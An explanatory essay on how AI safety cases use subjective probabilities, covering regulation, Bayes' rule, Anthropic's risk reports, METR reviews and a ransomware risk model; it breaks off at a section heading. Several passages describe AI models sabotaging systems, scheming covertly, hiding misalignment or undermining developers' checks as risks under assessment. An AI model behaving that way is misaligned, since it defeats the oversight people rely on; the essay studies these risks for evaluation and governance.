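# Subjective probabilities in AI safety cases when no base-rate data exist

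## Safety cases and the kinds of probability found in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades, and since 2024 researchers and some developers have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose a developer gives a regulator a safety case that puts the chance of catastrophe from its new model below 1 in 20,000. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in a worked case for a fictional robotics company. No AI model has ever caused such a catastrophe, so the developer can't have reached the number by counting past cases, and the regulator has to decide what to do with it.

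The regulator could treat the number like a measured failure rate, strike it out, or accept it on conditions. A sensible choice depends on how the developer arrived at the number and what it is the probability of, and safety cases leave much room for confusion about both.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Every safety case argues for a conclusion, called its top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about hacking, with the top-level claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument splits this into two sub-claims, that the model gives attackers no extra help with familiar kinds of cyberattack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. It then keeps dividing these until evidence can bear directly on each claim. One of the claims under new kinds of attack, for example, concerns the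 emergency procedure for taking the model offline, and the evidence for it is a successful drill.

A drill is weak evidence of how staff will act in a real emergency unless it resembles one. In the notation that Barrett and colleagues use, the writer of a safety case must state the assumption that the drill is realistic as a separate claim, which a critic can then challenge. In their example, the critic has evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure. A specific doubt like this, which would undermine a step of the argument if it were true, is called a defeater. A critic can raise a defeater by giving evidence that a claim is false, questioning the quality of the evidence for it, or accepting the evidence but denying that the claim follows.

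### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases developed mainly in Britain. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which a nuclear plant needs a licence; an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso, in Italy, led to a European directive. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations made in 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law, according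 to the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator.

Under these regimes, the operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant, and an independent regulator that can forbid the activity challenges the case. The operator must show that it has reduced risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the risk it removes. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. While writing its case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

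None of this requires a single headline probability. In *Safety cases*, its current guidance for British nuclear inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation does ask operators to analyse how likely faults are and to point out where their own case is optimistic, uncertain or weak. The regulator issued that guidance as part of a reset. According to its announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to return safety cases to practical use, after a period in which operators wrote too many of them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

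In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended safety cases to AI developers and governments, partly because they are used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. How much of the older practice carried over to AI is disputed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective, find that the AI literature adopted the definition, the diagrams and the appeal to a good record in other industries, but they think it left out most of the work that produced that record.

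Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of frontier AI safety cases. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas frontier AI cases are mostly arguments, made once the model exists, that tests have found nothing alarming. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step in showing this. They also say that AI cases lack a systematic search for hazards, with agreed rules about which harms count. Without these, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms what its author already believed. And if developers drop the established methods, the success of safety cases in other fields is no longer a reason to use them for AI. That seems right, though it is an argument for adopting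 more of the established practice, which is what Feakins and colleagues want. They do credit the AI work with rigorous testing.

A missing hazard analysis makes it harder to assign probabilities, because a probability needs a defined event. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team including safety engineers examined Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share. The reviewers could find no definition of "severe harm" in the case and no published quantification of the risk, so they had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Any probability assigned to the original claim would have referred to an undefined event.

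The period and the amount of use matter as much as the size of the harm. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the same system can look very safe if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and dangerous if it is "some interaction causes harm this year". Suppose the chance of serious harm is one in a billion per conversation, and users hold a billion conversations a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such harm during the year is about 63%, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

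### Where a number can come from

Once the event is defined, a developer can estimate its probability by measuring a frequency, calculating it from a causal model, or asking people what they believe.

A measured frequency is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. AI developers have many measured frequencies for small events, such as a model complying with a forbidden request in testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes test results and records from real-world operation in its list of evidence for AI safety cases, along with structured expert judgement where measurements are incomplete.

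A causal model can give a probability for an event that nobody has seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how nuclear engineers combine fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, with event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and its backup also fails once in 100, the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that both fail together, even if they never have. This assumes that the pumps fail independently, so the estimate would be far too low in a flood that disabled both.

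A subjective probability is a number that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Risk analysts get these numbers from experts through elicitation, a structured way of questioning them. Ziosi and colleagues think elicitation may be necessary for rare and severe AI risks, where historical data are sparse or absent, but add that its proper use and its limits for frontier AI have not been studied enough.

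In practice, one figure often mixes all of these. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a version with invented numbers, a region has 1,000 measured attempts a year, of which 20 succeed. A simple causal model multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate, on the assumption that AI help with malware and deceptive emails raises that rate. Nobody has measured by how much, so experts look at the AI model's scores on hacking tests and judge that it would raise the success rate by half. This yields 10 extra successful attacks a year. If the experts had judged that the rate would triple, the result would have been 40. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which inputs are measurements and which are expert judgments.

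Researchers are building models along these lines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds, and uses benchmark scores to set the values in between. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026) compare such scenario-based estimates with Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that feed into it. A network handles dependence between causes better than a chain of multiplications does, but someone still has to fill in the tables, and for an unprecedented catastrophe many of the entries will be subjective probabilities.

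### The claim and the argument for it

A safety case can contain two different probabilities. The first is part of the claim, as in "the chance of harm above $X billion is at most Z%". The second is how confident we should be that the argument for this claim is sound.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Past records show that such forecasts were wrong 1 time in 20, so the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast." The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, rather than the weather itself. The difference is easier to see when the forecast is itself a probability, because the same "10% chance of rain" could come from an excellent method or from a glance out of the window.

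A developer can trade the strength of its claim against confidence in the argument for it. It can claim that its model poses no cyber risk, which is hard to argue convincingly, or make the weaker claim with the Z% in it, which is easier to defend. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of both quantities, but they don't say what the function is. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for car electronics and aircraft software, which specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. A manufacturer in those industries can support a probability by showing that it followed the standard.

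The forecaster's 95% rests on a record of earlier forecasts, each of which turned out right or wrong by the following evening. No AI developer has a record of earlier claims about catastrophe from which to work out how often its arguments are sound, so a statement of 95% confidence in a safety case is usually a subjective probability about an argument that already contains subjective probabilities. A claim of "below 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence" also leaves a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, without specifying how likely catastrophe would be in that case.

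Some safety engineers prefer safety claims that contain no probabilities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a safety claim should cover every foreseen state of a system and its surroundings, with the aim of eliminating losses, whereas risk management only keeps them below a tolerable probability. Such a claim still rests on assumptions about which states there are, so the question of how much confidence those assumptions deserve remains.

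### Reference classes and base rates

A measured frequency depends on which cases are counted, and this difficulty affects the other kinds of number too. Consider a 23-year-old nurse who lives in a village and drives a fast car. Her insurer might find that 9% of drivers under 25 have an accident in a given year, as do 3% of nurses, 4% of people in villages and 7% of owners of that car. Each of these figures is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a known set of comparable cases, and each set is a reference class. All four rates are correct and she belongs to all four classes, so it is unclear which rate to use for her chance of an accident. The insurer could narrow the class to young village nurses with fast cars, but it may insure only two of them, which is too few for a useful rate.

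This is the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of it also affect interpretations that don't define probability as frequency, including the one that treats probability as degree of belief, though people often assume otherwise. An expert who gives a personal judgement instead of counting cases has still, openly or not, treated the case as being like some things and unlike others.

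The choice of reference class can determine the probability assigned to a catastrophe from a new AI model. The rate of catastrophe among all AI models released so far is zero, but this offers limited reassurance about a new model, because its developer built it to do things the old ones could not. The hacking example from Barrett and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. One step takes as its premise that no earlier new kind of cyberattack caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and concludes that a new kind of attack made possible by AI would not do so either. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that attacks devised by people are the right reference class for attacks devised with AI.

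### Bayes' rule

Base rates matter even to someone who has good evidence about the particular case. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 in 20 is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Forensic scientists also use likelihood ratios to report evidence in court.

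Suppose that 1 beehive in 20 loses its queen over the winter. In spring a beekeeper opens a hive and sees no eggs. This happens in 8 out of 10 hives without a queen and, because eggs are easy to miss, in 1 out of 10 hives with one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8. Prior odds of 1 to 19 become posterior odds of 8 to 19, a probability of about 30% that the queen is gone. In a milder district where only 1 hive in 200 loses its queen, an equally reliable inspection with the same result would give a probability of about 4%.

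Barrett and colleagues point out that a high posterior in a safety case may owe little to the evidence, since the author may have been nearly certain from the start. A developer who was 98% sure of a claim before testing and is 99% sure afterwards has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. One who moved from 50% to 90% has evidence with a ratio of 9, and a better argument, despite the lower final figure. Further tests add most when their results would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who had already seen the earlier results, so running nearly the same test again adds little.

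The rule also shows how a figure of 1 in 20,000 could arise. Suppose the developer starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that its model would cause a catastrophe, and its test results are 20 times more probable if the model is harmless than if it is not. The posterior is then about 1 in 20,000. A regulator who accepts the same test results but starts with a prior of 1 in 100 ends at about 1 in 2,000.

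## What the rules ask for and what developers submit

A regulator can dispute a developer's prior only if the developer has stated one, and as of late 2026 the main laws on frontier AI don't require that. The European Union asks developers to estimate the probability of harm but lets them do it in words. California and New York define a catastrophe by casualties and dollar damage but use adjectives to describe its likelihood. So most of the estimates developers submit are in words, even in Anthropic's August 2026 report, which uses the words as terms in an equation.

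### The law in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework, which is a company policy for identifying, assessing and controlling catastrophic risks.

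The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can present the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A developer could therefore submit a probability of "1 in 20,000", a semi-quantitative score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, or a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", which are among the Code's own examples. The developer also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. These must be measurable, but they can be based on a model's capabilities, such as how well it does on a biology test, without any mention of probability.

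The European Commission's AI Office reviews what signatories submit. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use these powers to ask how a developer arrived at "moderate". But a developer doesn't need a licence to release a model, as a company does to operate a nuclear plant in Britain, and the Code sets no maximum probability for the AI Office to compare the answer with.

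California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

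A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to avoid numbers. The state has a much clearer standard to try to enforce when a company promises to keep the risk "below 1 in 10,000" than when it promises to keep the risk "acceptable".

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. "Unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as "material" in California's law,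 and neither state sets a probability threshold.

### Risk tolerances in developers' frameworks

A developer could still choose a threshold for itself. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, looked for one in the frameworks that 12 companies had published by late 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

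Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it as a probability and a severity, following the ordinary definition of risk in safety standards, which Ziosi and colleagues also use. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

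A missing risk tolerance affects the rest of a framework. Frameworks mostly consist of if-then rules, for example that if a model scores above some level on a hacking test, the safeguards must block some share of attempted misuse. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues favour, the company justifies that level and that share by using a risk model to show that safeguards of this strength keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. A company with no stated tolerance has still accepted some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is, or easily tell when the company has raised it.

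These scores measure how far companies are from an ideal that SaferAI itself helped to write and that assumes companies should state probabilities. Not all safety standards assume this. Ziosi and colleagues quote a safety goal, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", that is testable but contains no probability. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement and that they scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Their finding about vague language doesn't depend on the ideal, since they would have given credit for a measurable condition stated in words.

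The companies may also lack the means to do better. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would score 75% on governance (who decides and who checks) but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. One possible explanation they offer is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk are still being developed.

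### Four ratings from February 2026

In their frameworks, developers promise to assess risks in the future. Anthropic has also published assessments, in a series of risk reports that cover all of its models, including those it uses only internally. A trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a new version of the company's safety policy, rates four threats in similar language.

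| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage: a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research: models speed up science and technology so much that they upset the balance of power or, if they have dangerous goals, cause catastrophes themselves | Very low |
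| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, made by individuals or small groups with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons, made by better-resourced groups | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic supports each rating with a long argument, and its rating for automated research drew partly on a staff survey. But the summary gives no probability range for "very low". The difference between "very low" and "very low but not negligible" is also unclear, since a reader could apply either to a 1 in 10,000 chance of global catastrophe.

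Numbers do appear in two footnotes to the discussion of sabotage. Anthropic says it prioritises forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. It reasons that a 50% increase would make the expected harm from sabotage about half as large as the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. The arithmetic is correct, but it is entirely relative. A 50% increase could take a probability from 2% to 3% or from 0.002% to 0.003%, and Anthropic doesn't say which is closer to its view.

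The February report also assesses a different event from the one defined in California's SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and says it addresses the SB 53 definition in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under the California law but would be far less severe than the harms the report covers. A "very low" rating for the larger event is weak evidence about the smaller one, which could be many times more likely.

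Anthropic concludes from these ratings that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test has to weight each harm by its probability. "Low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and for harms this large the difference could change the result.

### The equation of August 2026

Anthropic took a step towards calculation in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

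The quantity to estimate is the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations, after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic first splits it by source:

total risk = covered risk + risk by routes not on Anthropic's list + risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arose naturally in training and leads to harm by one of eight routes that Anthropic has listed. It is itself a sum of three parts. One is for known misalignment, the kinds that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. The others are for severe misalignment that nobody has found, which could be pervasive, showing up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Each part is a product:

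probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues for a series of claims, which fill the terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low | Low |
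| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Covered by the next rating | Low, with less confidence | Low |

Anthropic rates covered risk as "very low" based on these claims, then raises the rating to "low" because it has become less certain.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities. They are true by definition, since every case of misalignment is either known or unknown and either pervasive or not, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can measure the terms. That doubt is fair, but the equations can still be useful because Anthropic has to state separately how likely a problem is and how likely its safeguards are to contain it. A critic can then dispute one estimate without the other. Mowshowitz, for example, disputes the claim that Anthropic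 would probably contain pervasive misalignment, because it is hard to see why anyone would have contained a problem that nobody had noticed.

The equation can't yield a result, because Anthropic's words allow very different numbers. Suppose the missing harm term in the second row of the table is one full catastrophe. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and assumes that safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm gets about 1 in 33,000. Another reader uses 5%, where "very unlikely" starts on the official scale of the US intelligence agencies, and assumes that safeguards would prevent 60%. That reader gets 1 in 50, which is more than 600 times higher. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 20,000 would approve the model on the first reading and reject it on the second.

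The units are also an obstacle, because the probability and the unprevented share are numbers between 0 and 1, while harm is an amount that has to be measured in deaths, dollars or fractions of a catastrophe. Anthropic can't get "very low" from "high × low × low" until it specifies the unit and how much counts as low.

No part of the total risk can be negative, so the total is at least as large as its largest part. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so, as Mowshowitz points out, the total can't be lower than "low". If "low" means ten times as much risk as "very low", then covered risk, rated "very low", contributes only a tenth as much as engineered misalignment, even though Anthropic breaks covered risk down in the most detail and treats engineered misalignment as a single item. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't intend the words to be comparable in this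 way, but then it isn't clear how it adds them up.

The terms also all depend on the first claim Anthropic lists, which is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. This claim isn't a term in the equation, but much of the evidence for the other ratings is that Anthropic looked for signs of trouble and found none, which is reassuring only if the signs would have been visible. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

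If "unlikely" here means a 10% chance that the models have such capabilities, and models that have them would have a 20% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, that possibility alone contributes 2 percentage points to a probability that Anthropic calls "very low". Anthropic may believe that both figures are far smaller, but readers have to supply their own to check whether "very low" follows from "unlikely".

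### From "very low" to "low"

When Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it again explained its change of rating, writing that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* adds that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' capabilities.

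A developer can reasonably raise its risk estimate because of uncertainty. If it is 95% sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but thinks there is a 5% chance that it has misunderstood its model and the risk is 1 in 100, its overall probability should be about 1 in 1,700, with most of that coming from the 5% case. When Anthropic describes its estimate in words rather than numbers, an outsider can see that it rose but can't tell whether it rose sixfold, as in this example, or by a tenth.

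Anthropic has also handled uncertainty in two ways. In February it rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as "low" and noted "substantial uncertainty" alongside the rating. In August it changed the rating itself because of uncertainty about misalignment. Barrett and colleagues would distinguish between a claim and the confidence that the argument for it deserves. A regulator who reads "low" in both reports can't assume that both ratings account for uncertainty in the same way, and would do better to ask separately for the risk rating and the confidence in the argument for it.

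### What outside reviewers could check

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers the August section with the equation. The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access to information that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.

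A reviewer with that kind of access can check whether the argument is coherent, whether it omits a route to harm, and whether the evidence it describes would support its claims. To check whether a safeguard's failure rate is "somewhat low", the reviewer would also need the test results and some agreement about which rates count as somewhat low.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had earlier concluded that the section did not adequately support its February rating of the risk as very low. Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review. METR (2026) published the review in May, together with an updated version that anticipates changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. A verbal rating can therefore fail a review, because reviewers can judge an argument too weak for its conclusion without knowing exactly which probability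 the conclusion stands for.

METR had much more evidence for the August report's section on automated research, because it had a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic hasn't published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold because data can bear on whether a model has crossed it. Their agreement that the risk is "low" is harder to interpret, since nothing shows that they mean the same probability.

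### OpenAI's safety cases and Amodei's proposal

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The earlier review partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases too late. OpenAI's description of a safety case as an evidence-based argument leaves open whether it should contain a probability.

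In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government could enforce that waiting period, but it doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. An official with the power to block risky training would still have to decide how much risk is too much, and if a developer described the risk only as "low", the official would have to guess what the developer meant.

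Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the discussion about outside auditors is premature, because AI companies don't currently make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or show to be false. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A law could require companies to state their claims in a standard form, with probabilities if legislators wanted them, but companies would still lack settled ways to measure this risk.

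## The case for requiring numbers

A regulator with the power to block a model can't wait for settled methods, because allowing the model and forbidding it both imply a view of the odds. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $10 billion if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the regulator wants the expected benefits to outweigh the expected losses, it should approve the model only if

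probability of catastrophe < benefit ÷ (benefit + loss)

which here is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator who approves the model but declines to discuss probabilities has still acted as if the chance were lower than that.

Even if a regulator only applies a rule, such as a ban on any model that passes a certain biology test, whoever wrote the rule decided how much risk to allow when they chose the pass mark. A regulator that refused to weigh mass deaths against economic benefits would still have to decide how small a chance of mass deaths to disregard, since nobody can show that a model's chance of causing them is exactly zero.

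Supporters of requiring numbers argue that a developer should write down its probability so that others can dispute it. They can hold this view without believing that the number is accurate. If a developer writes "1 in 20,000" and a critic thinks the chance is 1 in 200, the two can compare assumptions to find the source of the hundredfold difference. If the developer writes only "very low", the critic may not discover that they disagree.

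### Betting prices and coherence

The case for requiring numbers needs an account of what a probability means when it isn't based on a frequency. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti each explained a person's probabilities in terms of the bets that person would accept.

Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if thieves steal a developer's model this year. An analyst's probability of a theft is the price at which the analyst would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Suppose that price is 30p, and the analyst's price for a ticket that pays £1 if nobody steals the model is 60p. An opponent can then buy both tickets from the analyst for 90p. Exactly one of them will pay out £1, so the analyst loses 10p whatever happens. If the two prices added up to 110p, the opponent would instead sell the analyst both tickets and again make 10p for certain.

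Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The analyst can prevent this one only by making the two prices add up to £1, as required by the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. Similar bets can be made against anyone whose prices break the other basic rules of probability. A converse theorem shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey all the rules, and such prices are called coherent. Regulators don't actually make these bets, but the bets show that an analyst with incoherent prices has valued the same thing in two different ways.

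A regulator can check whether a developer's probabilities are coherent even without data. If a developer puts the chance of any catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 and the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, at least one figure is wrong, because the chance of any catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of a biological one.

The argument doesn't show that coherent numbers are accurate. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 and the chance of no catastrophe at 19,999 in 20,000 is coherent, and so is a critic who says 1 in 20 and 19 in 20. No opponent can be sure of profiting from either, although one of them must be badly wrong. The argument also assumes that the analyst has a single price for buying and selling. Someone who knows very little might buy the theft ticket only below 5p and sell it only above 60p, and no opponent could force a sure loss on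 that person either.

### A ransomware model, step by step

Analysts can turn coherent numbers into defensible ones by breaking a risk into parts that experts know something about. SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks, has published a procedure for this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of these, ransomware against small firms, shows how the method works.

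The analysts first describe each possible attack by its attacker, victim and method, which gives about 560 combinations. They narrow these to nine scenarios by asking which are common, realistic and likely to become worse with AI. In the ransomware scenario, the attackers are a criminal group in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They break into a firm through a flaw in its internet-facing software, then lock its files and threaten to publish what they have stolen.

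Next comes the causal chain. The expected loss in a year is a product of four factors:

number of groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The analysts break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attack tactics. The attackers must gain access, run their own code, spread through the network and so on, and in the model an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Experts therefore estimate the chance that each step works given that the previous one did, and the analysts multiply the estimates. If attackers can try two independent ways to complete a step, the analysts calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, if one works half the time and the other 40% of the time, that chance is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%.

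The analysts then estimate the probabilities in the chain for a world without useful AI, using police and industry statistics, case studies and the advice of an expert reviewer. To test this kind of review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with false reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person working in a field with plenty of data.

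Nobody has statistics on attacks with AI models that don't exist yet, so experts have to estimate how AI would change each factor. To make this concrete, the analysts take tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and rank them by difficulty. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if it had full access to an AI model and a particular task was the hardest that model could complete. The ransomware risk model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert must make 50 estimates.

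Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every estimate, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, and afterwards gave a final set of estimates on their own.

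The analysts turn each answer into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of groups, they use a curve whose average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of groups is 150 and the curve runs from 100 to 500, the average is 200. The average is higher than the most likely number because the true number could be much larger than 150 but not much smaller.

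Finally, a computer simulates the whole chain many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies. Here are two such runs with invented values:

| Factor | One run | Another run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 100 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $500,000 |
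| Loss in the year | $8 million | $150 million |

No factor differs by more than two and a half times between the runs, but the losses differ almost twentyfold. After thousands of runs, the analysts have a distribution of yearly losses, from which they can read the average or the chance that losses exceed any given amount.

### What the nine experts disagreed about

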